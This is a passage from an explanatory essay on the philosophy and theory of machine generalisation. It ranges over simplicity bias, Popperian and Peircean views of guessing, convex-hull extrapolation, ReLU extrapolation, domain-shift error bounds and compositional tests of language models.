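Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, nevertheless defend a simplicity bias that is meant to work in every interesting field. They use algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a string of labels by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million labels that alternate between yes and no need only a short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about as long as the list. Lattimore and Hutter give an algorithm that performs well, under reasonable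 assumptions, on all problems whose labels are compressible in this sense. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the theorem averages over labellings that are nearly all incompressible. But the bias still assumes that the problems people care about have a short description. That assumption has often held in science, but the data already in hand cannot guarantee that it will hold next time.

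### Equal losses, different models

A language model trains on so much text that one might expect it to have no untried bowls left. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue that even unlimited text would leave gaps. Their argument starts from the way developers measure success. The test loss is a model's average loss on fresh text from the training distribution. If p is the true distribution of texts and q is the model's, the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

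KL(p, q) = sum over all texts x of p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each text's contribution carries the factor p(x). A text that never occurs therefore contributes nothing, and neither does anything the model would write after an opening that never occurs.

They illustrate this with an artificial language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A string is legal exactly when it has as many a's as b's (the counting rule) and no a comes after a b (the order rule). The opening "abaa" already breaks the order rule, so no continuation can make it legal. Given this opening, one trained model might add "bb", which gives three of each letter and so keeps the counting rule, while another might add "aa" and break both rules. The two models could still assign the same probability to every legal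 string. They would then have the same test loss, and no amount of further text from the training distribution would distinguish them. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable when even unlimited data cannot determine it.

The probability of a continuation is the probability of the whole string divided by that of its opening. Here both are zero, so the training distribution leaves the probability of "bb" undefined and does not make it the correct continuation. A model that adds "bb" keeps one of two regularities after the other has failed, but nothing in the data requires it to.

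Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network inside today's language models, on this language and gave it eight-letter openings that never begin a legal string. It kept the counting rule in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did. They then trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, using helpful examples for one and deliberately misleading ones for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but kept the counting rule at very different rates. Since the test loss could not explain why a model kept the rule, they attribute the first model's 43.7 per cent to its inductive bias. That bias was unreliable, since the model broke the rule in more than half of cases, and the experiment used only a toy language.

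For ordinary text, it is more realistic to treat some openings as extremely rare than as impossible. In principle this removes the exact tie between models, but the differences in loss can be tiny. Suppose that one text in ten million starts with a certain kind of prompt, after which the right continuation has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. A model that swapped these two probabilities would favour the wrong continuation every time, yet its average loss per text would rise by only about 0.00000018. Reizinger and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model of text to prove a result of this kind about in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. They show that a model can be arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still give the wrong answer after a long enough list of examples.

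The proof shows that such models exist, not that training tends to produce them. In practice, language models do learn from examples in the prompt, and Reizinger and colleagues think researchers need to explain why, since a low loss doesn't. They list candidate biases from earlier work on neural networks. For instance, untrained networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and during training networks seem to learn roughly linear functions before more complicated ones. Many of these findings come from simplified mathematical models, so it's uncertain how far they apply to large language models.

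### Conjecture and elimination

Karl Popper thought the gap between data and rules showed that repetition cannot be the source of all a learner's expectations. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he describes an experiment in which someone held a lighted cigarette near some puppies' noses. They sniffed once and fled. A few days later they bounded away, sneezing, at the sight of a rolled piece of white paper. One experience had been enough, and the puppies treated the paper as the same sort of thing as the cigarette. Popper argued that two events count as a repetition only from some point of view, because no two events are alike in every respect. An animal must therefore have some expectations before anything can count as a repetition for it.

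David Miller's *Machine Guessing*, first presented in Moscow in 2011, develops this into an account of learning. Any experience belongs to countless types and so allows countless generalisations. Hypotheses must therefore come first, and experience can only exclude some of them. On this account, the oatmeal learner's six bowls eliminate 252 rules, and whichever remaining rule it adopts is a conjecture, not something extracted from the bowls.

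Miller does not call learning machines guessers. He uses "inference" for what follows rules and "guess" for what doesn't, and he denies that there is a logic of discovery, a set of rules for arriving at new hypotheses. When a program applies a procedure to data, somebody has already guessed that the procedure would suit the task. He allows that learning machines may be impressive engineering, but he calls their development "devoid of methodological significance".

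This helps the critics of machine guessing less than it seems to, because Miller also denies that people have a logic of discovery. If nobody has rules for producing new hypotheses, the lack of such rules cannot separate machines from people. His definition of a guess might still exclude programs, because every step a program takes follows a rule. But as with other definitions based on process, we cannot use it to predict which hypotheses a program will fail to produce.

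### Pietsch's inductive reading

Buchholz and Raidl argued in 2025 that neural networks refute hypotheses during training and choose new ones partly for their simplicity. In *Nothing New Under the Sun* (2026), Pietsch replies that this Popperian description doesn't fit language models, because networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights slightly after each batch of data. A Popperian scientist invents a bold hypothesis, exposes it to refutation and discards it if it fails, and nothing in gradient descent resembles that. This is a good objection to calling the training procedure scientific in Popper's sense. It is a weaker objection to the looser idea that networks learn by trial and error, which Popper attributed even to an amoeba.

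Pietsch holds that models learn instead by "variational induction", which infers what matters by varying the circumstances. Someone in an unfamiliar room can find out which switch works which ceiling light by flipping one switch at a time. Training text provides similar comparisons. Suppose it contains the sentence "The English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'" and three variants. In the first, "token" replaces "word" and the sentence still ends in "Hund". In the second, "French" replaces "German" and the sentence ends in "chien". In the third, "cat" replaces "dog" and the sentence ends in "Katze".

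A model has to predict the last word of each sentence. If it ignores the difference between "German" and "French", or between "dog" and "cat", it will get at least one sentence wrong and have a higher loss. It will also do worse if it treats the change from "word" to "token" as important. As gradient descent lowers the loss, the model gradually learns which differences matter for the prediction.

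But if the text contained only the first sentence and "The English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'", the change from "Hund" to "chat" could be due to the word "token", the animal, the language or some combination of these. Pietsch acknowledges that the data then leave the question open, and that some mechanism must select a simple model. He suggests that compression does this, because a layer with fewer units than the layer before it has to compress what it passes on. Because this selection is automatic, he sees no reason to stop calling the process induction.

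Pietsch's disagreement with the Popperians is therefore partly about terminology. Both sides describe a learner whose data fit several hypotheses and that needs something besides the data to choose among them. They differ over whether the learner had the hypotheses before the data arrived. Pietsch's answer is more convincing for gradient descent, since a network with random weights contains nothing recognisable as a hypothesis about "Hund". But his account doesn't help the critics either, because if induction needs a preference that the data do not supply, a system that only performs induction still goes beyond its data.

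### Whose bias is it?

A critic can accept all this and reply that the preference belongs to the designer, so the designer did the guessing. Popper made this point about an imaginary "induction machine". He did not doubt that someone could build one, but its architects would have to decide in advance what its world consisted of, which things in it counted as similar and what kinds of law the machine could find. vmasrani's blog post *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* includes another version, from Popper's *Realism and the Aim of Science*. Metal balls roll out of a pipe, and a machine with a magnetic needle, a colour detector and some counters might discover that 40 of every hundred steel balls are yellow. According to Popper, the machine succeeds because its builders have made a world that suits its method, and it could not find out by induction whether the method would suit another world.

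The reply is correct about the oatmeal learner, since somebody chose its three features and decided that every extra feature should halve a rule's weight. It is less accurate about a pretrained language model, because training data can teach a model preferences as well as facts. The developers choose the tokens, the network's structure, the loss and the training texts, but as Pietsch points out, the assumptions built into the network do not concern language itself. The weights start out as small random numbers, so all the words in a sentence initially have about the same influence on the next word. The model has to learn from training that "German" matters to "Hund". In the experiment by Reizinger and colleagues, extra examples also changed how the model treated illegal openings without changing its test loss.

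The preferences a model has learned then act as its bias when it meets a new problem. In the simplified setting that Reizinger and colleagues use for in-context learning, every training document comes from some underlying concept θ, which occurs with probability p₀(θ). A model that has learned this distribution well should weigh the concepts that might lie behind a new prompt as

weight of θ ∝ p(prompt | θ) × p₀(θ)

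Suppose a prompt contains the sums 7 + 5 = 14, 6 + 3 = 11 and 5 + 5 = 12. They are correct in base eight, but they also fit the rule "add in base ten, then add two". For 2 + 3, base eight gives 5 and the second rule gives 7. If the training text often discussed number bases but rarely the second rule, p₀ would favour base eight and the model should answer 5, even though the examples fit both rules equally well and no developer ranked one above the other.

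The critic can reply that pretraining is a learning problem too, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it, and that its bias does come from the network's design and the training procedure. That is true, but people did not choose their first biases either. The online notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* calls it a fairly strong result that a blank slate learns nothing, whether it is a machine, a baby or a scientist, and suggests that the restrictions on human hypotheses probably come from natural selection. Popper wrote that people are born expecting to find regularities, and that a newborn in some sense expects to be fed, though such expectations can be wrong.

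Peirce gave a similar answer to the puzzle of why human guesses succeed so often. Any fact has far too many possible explanations for people to find true ones by luck. He proposed that the human mind developed under the influence of the laws of nature and so inherited an affinity with nature, an instinct that inclines people towards the right sort of hypothesis. He did not think people could justify their guesses with reasons, and Miller quotes him as saying in 1903 that nobody can give an exact reason for his best guesses. If an inherited inclination that the guesser neither chose nor can justify doesn't disqualify human guesses, a learned one shouldn't disqualify a model's.

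Peirce thought human instincts developed in contact with nature itself. A language model's preferences, by contrast, come mostly from what people have written, so its affinity with nature is largely second-hand. One would expect these preferences to work well where people have written a lot that is true, and less well where the written record is thin or mistaken.

### From predicting to introducing concepts

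This is enough for a weak guess. The oatmeal learner makes one whenever it labels a bowl it hasn't tried. A program that always answered "not tasty" would also make one, so it takes very little to go beyond the data.

For middle guesses, the argument removes the objection in principle. A model that chooses base eight over the odder rule is using concepts it already has to adopt a hypothesis that goes beyond what the three sums imply, and a learned preference is enough for that. The argument doesn't show whether a particular model's preferences are good. The toy transformer kept the counting rule less than half the time, and only tests can establish how often a large model chooses well.

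A preference among existing rules is not enough for a strong guess. All 256 oatmeal rules were available before the learner tasted anything, and they use only temperature, colour and smell. If salt made oatmeal tasty, no preference among these rules could lead the learner to that idea. Frankfurt made a similar objection to Peirce, that someone must already have thought of a hypothesis before Peirce's schema can be used to recommend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt considered reading abduction as a filter for choosing which hypotheses deserve testing. An inductive bias can act as such a filter, but filtering does not produce new hypotheses.

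A language model isn't necessarily confined in the way the oatmeal learner is. It gives some probability, however small, to every text, including one that defines a concept nobody has thought of yet. No-free-lunch theorems and non-identifiability don't settle whether training could ever make such a text likely enough to appear, or whether anything in the model would distinguish it from the countless useless texts that are equally new.

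## Whether predicting on new inputs counts as extrapolation

A common defence of machine learning is that trained models already go beyond their data. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) make this claim precise in geometric terms and argue that current models almost always extrapolate. Their paper is not about guessing, and how much it supports the defence depends on what "outside the data" means.

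### Outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. On a line, it is the stretch between the lowest and the highest point. On a board with pins in it, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. In any number of dimensions, a point x lies in the hull of the training points x₁ … x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

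x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N, where every a is at least 0 and the a's sum to 1

Balestriero and colleagues classify a prediction as interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and as extrapolation otherwise. If each pixel is one coordinate, a 28 × 28 image is a point in 784 dimensions.

A point lies outside the hull if it is further out than every training point in even one direction, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has a great many directions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is also close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner ball with 95 per cent of the radius holds only 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the volume, about 0.6 per cent. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this fact to argue that learning from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the training and test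 cases come from the same distribution.

To say how many training points would be enough, Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of N training points tends to 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about eleven trillion points. The theorem only describes what happens as d grows without limit, so the threshold of 3.2 points it gives for 10 dimensions cannot be taken literally. Enclosing any volume in ten dimensions takes at least 11 points.

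The formula also seems to apply to a different question: when at least one of the N points is likely to lie inside the hull of the others. The chance that a new point lands in the hull equals the share of the ball that the hull fills. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) reports a much higher threshold for that, roughly d^(d/2) points. For points drawn from a cube, the threshold is about 2.139^d.

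| Approximate number of training points needed | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, formula in Balestriero and colleagues | 3.2 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Ball, threshold in Chakraborti and colleagues | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Cube, threshold in Chakraborti and colleagues | 2,000 | 10³³ |

The correction makes the geometric argument stronger, since nobody will ever collect 10³³ examples of anything.

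Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, since these are not random points in a ball. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR) and larger photographs (ImageNet). They either cropped each image to a central patch or shrank the whole image, and varied how many pixels remained. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell roughly exponentially as the number of pixels rose, and was negligible long before the images reached full size.

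A network might still interpolate among its features, the numbers that its later layers compute from the pixels. ResNet18, a standard image network, produces 512 features. Balestriero and colleagues picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random and counted how many test images fell inside the training hull.

| Test images inside the hull, trained ResNet18 | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
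| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Larger photographs | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A ResNet18 with random weights gave similar figures for the photographs, so training had not moved the test images inside the convex hull of the training images. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that classifying images requires extrapolation in a space of 64 features, but calls the extent of this extrapolation "significant yet limited".

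Networks nevertheless classify most such images correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that position relative to the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform, and they call for a better geometric definition. Their result is therefore weak evidence for the defenders. If nearly every test image is outside the hull, the easy ones are too, and classifying those correctly shows little ability to extrapolate.

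### Interpolating along a curved surface

Suppose a program learns to tell the time from the position of the tip of a clock's hour hand, and the hand is one unit long. Its two training examples are twelve o'clock, with the tip at (0, 1), and three o'clock, with the tip at (1, 0). The test is half past one, when the tip is at about (0.71, 0.71). The coordinates of each training example add up to 1, so the coordinates of any weighted average of the two also add up to 1. The test coordinates add up to about 1.41, so the test lies outside their convex hull. But if the input is the hand's angle instead, the training examples are at 0 and 90 degrees and the test is at 45, halfway between them.

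More examples would not change the result in coordinates, because no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. A program trained on an example for every minute would still be extrapolating, by this definition, if it were tested on a time halfway between two of them. The hull of the two training tips also contains points that the tip of the hand never reaches, such as (0.5, 0.5).

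Balestriero and colleagues know that curved data behave like this. In one experiment, they drew points from a one-dimensional curve winding through a high-dimensional space. The number of examples needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. They conclude that a simple underlying structure does not restore interpolation. The clock example suggests instead that the hull is the wrong boundary for curved data.

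François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, draws the boundary differently in a passage from his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that appears in *Why deep learning works*. If the input to a digit classifier is a 28 × 28 grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grids, but hardly any of them look like digits. According to the manifold hypothesis, the grids that look like digits lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions. Moving along this surface can turn one digit into another through shapes that still look handwritten. Averaging two digits pixel by pixel usually gives a smudge instead, just as the midpoint between two positions of a clock hand's tip is a point the tip never reaches. On Chollet's account, a network learns an approximation of this surface and handles new inputs by interpolating along it. He therefore attributes generalisation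 mostly to the structure of information in the world rather than to the model.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this idea on networks that classify digits and small photographs. The last hidden layer of each network had 128 units. He trained a second network to compress their 128 values to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct the original values, then fed the reconstructions back into the original classifier. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. At those sizes, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

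With 16 numbers per image, only about half of the images fell inside the hull, which let him compare those inside with those outside. Distance to the nearest training example predicted mistakes more reliably than position relative to the hull. An image inside the hull but far from every example was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside it but close to an example was usually classified correctly. In most of his comparisons, the better networks showed this pattern more strongly. Chollet calls success on inputs close to the training examples "local generalization".

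Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation. No corner of a cube lies in the hull of the other corners, but when they used eight popular methods to plot the corners of high-dimensional cubes in two dimensions, many corners ended up surrounded by others. The warning is a weaker objection to Bonnasse-Gahot's work, because his classifiers worked just as well from the compressed description, so whatever the compression lost was not necessary for classification.

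His networks were small, though, and neither paper measured a language model. A language model typically represents each token by thousands of numbers, so by the hull argument almost every new sentence would probably fall outside the hull of the training data, even a light paraphrase of a sentence the model had seen. A critic would not be impressed by extrapolation in that sense. But the phrase "mere interpolation" can understate what a program has learned. The clock program receives coordinates, and it has to learn to work out an angle from them before it can interpolate between angles.

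### What networks do far from their data

Inputs far from all the training examples are a more demanding test, because closeness to those examples can't explain success on them. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out what a common kind of network does with such inputs. Its units, called ReLUs, pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The graph of the network's output consists of straight pieces joined at bends, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last bend.

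Xu and colleagues prove how quickly the line straightens for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the network's predictions approaches a constant, and its difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became straight almost immediately outside the training range, where a straight line fitted them with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

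If the true rule is curved, the prediction goes wrong. For example, a network that has learned y = x² between −2 and 2 might continue with the curve's slope at x = 2, which is 4. At x = 10 it would predict 4 + 4 × 8 = 36, but the right answer is 100. The networks in the experiments failed this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

If the true rule is linear, the same linear extrapolation gives the right answer at any distance from the training data, but only if those data cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input fixed during training, or allowed some inputs only negative values, the errors rose sharply. They compare this to training on photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Such data lack some combinations of features, and a network can make mistakes on the missing ones.

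People can also build the right curve into the network. Xu and colleagues studied networks that find the shortest route through a graph, such as a road map. A standard method repeats one step:

distance to u = the smallest, over all neighbours v, of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

Taking a minimum is non-linear, while adding two numbers is linear. A network designed to take the minimum had to learn only the addition, and it succeeded on maps with sizes, structures and road lengths not seen in training. A network that summed over the neighbours instead had to learn the minimum as well, and it extrapolated badly.

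Their experiment on gravity is more relevant to the dispute about guessing. A network had to predict the next velocities of several bodies from their masses, positions and current velocities, and it did poorly with masses or distances outside the training range. Xu and colleagues then supplied an extra input for each pair of bodies, the mass of one multiplied by the displacement between them and divided by the cube of their distance. The network now extrapolated better, even though this input could be computed from the original ones and so added no information. The input is Newton's law of gravity without its constant, so the network improved because people had given it the physical hypothesis.

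Language models contain operations other than ReLUs, so the straight-line theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained on a wide range of text may learn useful non-linear features, and may also form internal representations of unfamiliar inputs that are close to those of familiar ones. They offer this as a possible explanation of earlier results but do not test it.

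More recent mathematics is more favourable to extrapolation. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a learner can approximate a smooth function of very many variables outside the range of its data, with an error that keeps shrinking as the size of the approximation grows. The loss of accuracy from leaving the range can even be smaller in high dimensions. With one variable, the error falls exponentially inside the range, but with stable extrapolation it can fall only as a power of the approximation's size outside it. With infinitely many variables, the error falls as a power both inside and outside the range, though possibly with a smaller power outside. One of the main theorems requires the learner to know in advance how strongly the function depends on each variable, which is again an assumption the data do not supply.

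### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask when someone can trust a model on data from a new distribution. Their example is a spam filter trained on the email of one group of users (the source) and then installed for a new user (the target). For every hypothesis h that the learner could choose from a set H, they prove, with a confidence one can set in advance, that

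target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

The source error is the share of the old users' email that the filter misjudges. The divergence measures how different the two collections of email are for this learner. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of hypotheses in H, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Estimating it does not require knowing which of the new user's messages are spam.

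The sampling term accounts for the limited number of messages behind such an estimate. It grows with the flexibility of H, which theorists measure by its VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 100, a million messages from each side and 95 per cent confidence, the term is still about 0.22. For a network with billions of adjustable numbers, it would usually exceed 1, making the bound uninformative because an error rate can't be higher than 1 anyway. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what success depends on than for predicting a language model's error.

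The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single hypothesis in H can achieve. If the new user marks as spam the messages everyone else wants to read, no single filter suits both, and λ is large. Unlike the divergence, λ depends on the correct labels in the target, so the learner can't calculate it from unlabelled messages.

The eight kinds of oatmeal show how the terms trade off. The source is the six bowls that were tried, none of them tasty, and the target is the two untried bowls, both hot and bright. If H contains all 256 rules, some pair of rules agrees on all six source bowls and disagrees on both target bowls. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound is at least 1 and doesn't rule out any error rate on the target.

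Now suppose the learner considers only two rules, "no bowl is tasty" and "all smelly bowls are tasty". These disagree on half of the source bowls and half of the target bowls, so the divergence is zero. The learner chooses "no bowl is tasty", which has no source error, and only λ is left. (There is no sampling term, because the example includes every bowl.)

| True rule | λ | Highest target error the bound allows | Actual target error |
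| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bowl is tasty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot, bright, smelly bowls are tasty | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Hot, bright, odourless bowls are tasty | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| All hot, bright bowls are tasty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner has the same six observations in every row. Narrowing the set of hypotheses, a strong inductive bias, removes the divergence but puts all the risk in λ. The learner is guaranteed to succeed on the new bowls only if the assumption behind the narrow set is right.

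The bound is also only an upper limit on error. Suppose a model is trained on sums in base ten and then given sums marked "base eight", a phrase absent from its training data. Two hypotheses could agree on every base-ten sum and disagree on every marked one, so the bound permits complete failure. But a model that happened to handle the mark correctly would still get every sum right.

### Extrapolation without a hypothesis

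Image classifiers succeed outside the convex hull of their training data, and a ReLU network with suitable training data can follow a linear rule to any distance. These results refute a crude version of the critics' argument, that a statistical learner can only fill the gaps between its examples. But a digit classifier picks one of ten labels that its designers supplied, so its answers are weak guesses whether the image lies inside or outside the hull.

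Far from its training data, the ReLU network predicts a straight line whether the true rule is linear, quadratic or a cosine. The network's units impose that shape, so the line is not a response to evidence about which rule holds. This weakens the case for the network as a better candidate for a middle guess, even though extending a straight line for ever goes far beyond what the data imply.

Peirce's distinction between induction and abduction explains why distance from the data is the wrong test. His formula for the volume of water would not explain why water expands, even if a physicist used it far outside the measured range. A doctor who sees a feverish patient during a flu epidemic may have seen a hundred similar cases, but her diagnosis is still a hypothesis about a virus she can't see. Showing that a model interpolates or extrapolates therefore doesn't establish whether it can make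 middle guesses. A test of that ability has to give the model observations that several explanations would fit, and check whether it arrives at a good one.

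## Whether models can combine known parts in new ways

A middle guess uses only concepts that the guesser already has, so a model that couldn't combine familiar parts in new ways would never make one. Contamination makes this ability hard to test in a commercial model, because its training text may already contain a supposedly new combination. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this "combination leakage" and say it gets worse as models are trained on more text. The firmest evidence comes from training a model from scratch on small artificial tasks and testing it on combinations held back from training. Other researchers fine-tune an existing model, continuing its training on a small set of new examples. They don't know what was in its earlier training text, but that text is unlikely to include the notation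 they invented.

### Early tests, 2017 to 2023

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn conjectured that neural networks cannot generalise strongly. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the many later attempts to prove them wrong as inconclusive.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a standard test of this question. Someone who learns a made-up verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". The paper's data set, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left", for example, means turning left and then jumping. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading method in machine translation.

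When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of them right. They then trained networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best result was 20.8 per cent, and it rose to only 60.2 per cent when they gave the network the number of actions to produce. In a third test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own but used the other verbs in every construction, and the networks failed badly on commands such as "jump twice".

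*Jump to better conclusions* replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Other model designs did better. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement from that separation, and *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) cites work in which convolutional networks also improved, though their errors followed no clear pattern. Similar doubts about composition arose for transformers. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues represented the steps of fixed procedures as graphs and found that transformers can do worse as the graphs become more complex.

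### Two operations on letters

The networks that failed on SCAN had to give their answers without writing out any working. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, asked whether a chain of thought helps a model with problems unlike its training data. They made up problems from strings of letters and two operations. One operation, a cipher, replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem consists of a string and a list of operations, and the model has to write the result of each operation in turn.

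Zhao and colleagues tested a model on pairs of operations, scoring the working and the answer separately. The model was right every time on pairs from its training data. On a new pair of familiar operations, it got the whole chain right in 0.01 per cent of cases.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Working correct | Answer correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cipher–cipher, cipher–shift, shift–cipher | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
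| Cipher–shift, shift–cipher, shift–shift | Cipher–cipher | 100% | 0.01% |
| Cipher–shift | Shift–cipher | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–cipher | Cipher–shift | 0% | 100% |

The perfect answers in the last two rows are an accident. The cipher changes letters and the shift changes positions, so applying them in either order gives the same result. The model applied them in the order it had learned and got the intermediate string wrong but the final answer right, an error that scoring only the answers would have missed.

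A simple explanation for the failure on cipher–cipher is that whenever the cipher came first in that training set, the shift came second, so a model could predict the second step perfectly without reading the second instruction. Given APPLE and cipher–cipher, such a model would write NCCYR and then shift it to CCYRN, when the right answer is APPLE again. This fits Zhao and colleagues' report that the model fell back on the most similar pair from training, which they identify as cipher–shift.

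The model scored zero on combinations that included an operation it had never seen. This is weak evidence about composition, since nothing in the training data defined that operation.

Changes of length were nearly as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to make four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced a token in the question. Insertions did the most harm, and changes to the letters or operations mattered more than changes to the surrounding words. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, because deleting an operation from a question removes information needed to answer it.

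Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Model size doesn't explain their results. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, and saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion. The lack of variety in the training data is a more serious limitation. With two operations there are only four pairs, and training on three of them does little to teach a model that the two places in an instruction work independently. The failure was also easy to repair, since adding about 15 examples of the missing kind in every 100,000 was generally enough for the model to learn it quickly.

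### From reliable steps to a reliable chain

A chain that never occurred in training may still consist entirely of steps that did. A model that can translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by way of French, even if it has never seen the two languages paired. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem. For a task with T steps of k tokens each,

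risk on the whole task ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

"Risk" means average loss. R₁ is the model's average loss on the first step, R₂ its loss on the second, and so on, each measured with all the earlier steps correct. B is the largest loss that a single answer can incur. (Liang and colleagues cap the loss so that B is finite.)

The proof assumes that the model always picks the most probable token. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so its loss was at least log 2, or about 0.69. A step of k tokens that contains a mistake then has an average loss of at least 0.69/k per token. Mistakes must therefore be rare in a step with a low average loss, and if no step contains one, the final answer is right. If each step is a single token with an average loss of 0.001, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.001/0.69, or about 0.14 per cent, per step and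 1.3 per cent over nine steps. With 20 tokens per step and the same average loss, the limit for nine steps is 26 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the same model takes every step and always picks the most probable token. The model's input must also contain everything needed to work out the next step. The step risks refer to situations that come up in correct solutions of the new task, so training has to cover those situations. If it doesn't, Liang and colleagues add a penalty for the mismatch at every step. The whole task may therefore be out of distribution while its steps are in distribution or close to it.

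A second theorem shows that, with n training examples for each of T steps, the part of the error caused by limited data grows in proportion to √(T/n). Nine steps therefore make this part three times as large as one step does, not nine times, because all the steps train the same model. This advantage disappears if a fixed total number of examples is divided among the steps.

### Nine steps after training on three

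Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of symbols. There are six symbols and five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on short chains of operations and tested it on longer ones. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total, so sets with longer chains had fewer chains. Some models learned to write every intermediate result, while others had to give the answer directly.

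| Training chains | Intermediate results | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | Written | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Written | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Written | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 1 step | Not written | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | Not written | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
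| 3 and 5 steps | Not written | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

One model that wrote out its intermediate results solved 90 per cent of nine-step chains, although it had trained only on chains of up to five steps. No model solved more than 6 per cent of nine-step chains without writing out intermediate results.

In an experiment closer to the "jump" test in SCAN, Liang and colleagues removed one operation from all the multi-step training chains but kept it in the single-step examples. On nine-step chains, accuracy ranged from 66.7 per cent when the missing operation was duplicate to 87.1 per cent when it was reverse. The recurrent networks of 2017 failed at this kind of transfer, but Qwen3-4B had been pretrained on a great deal of text before it was trained on Atom-Task, so it didn't have to learn from scratch what a list of instructions is.

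The content of the intermediate steps matters too. At every step, the model normally copied out the current string and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed these reminders, average accuracy on seven-step chains dropped from 85.4 to 67.6 per cent, but accuracy on three-step chains barely changed.

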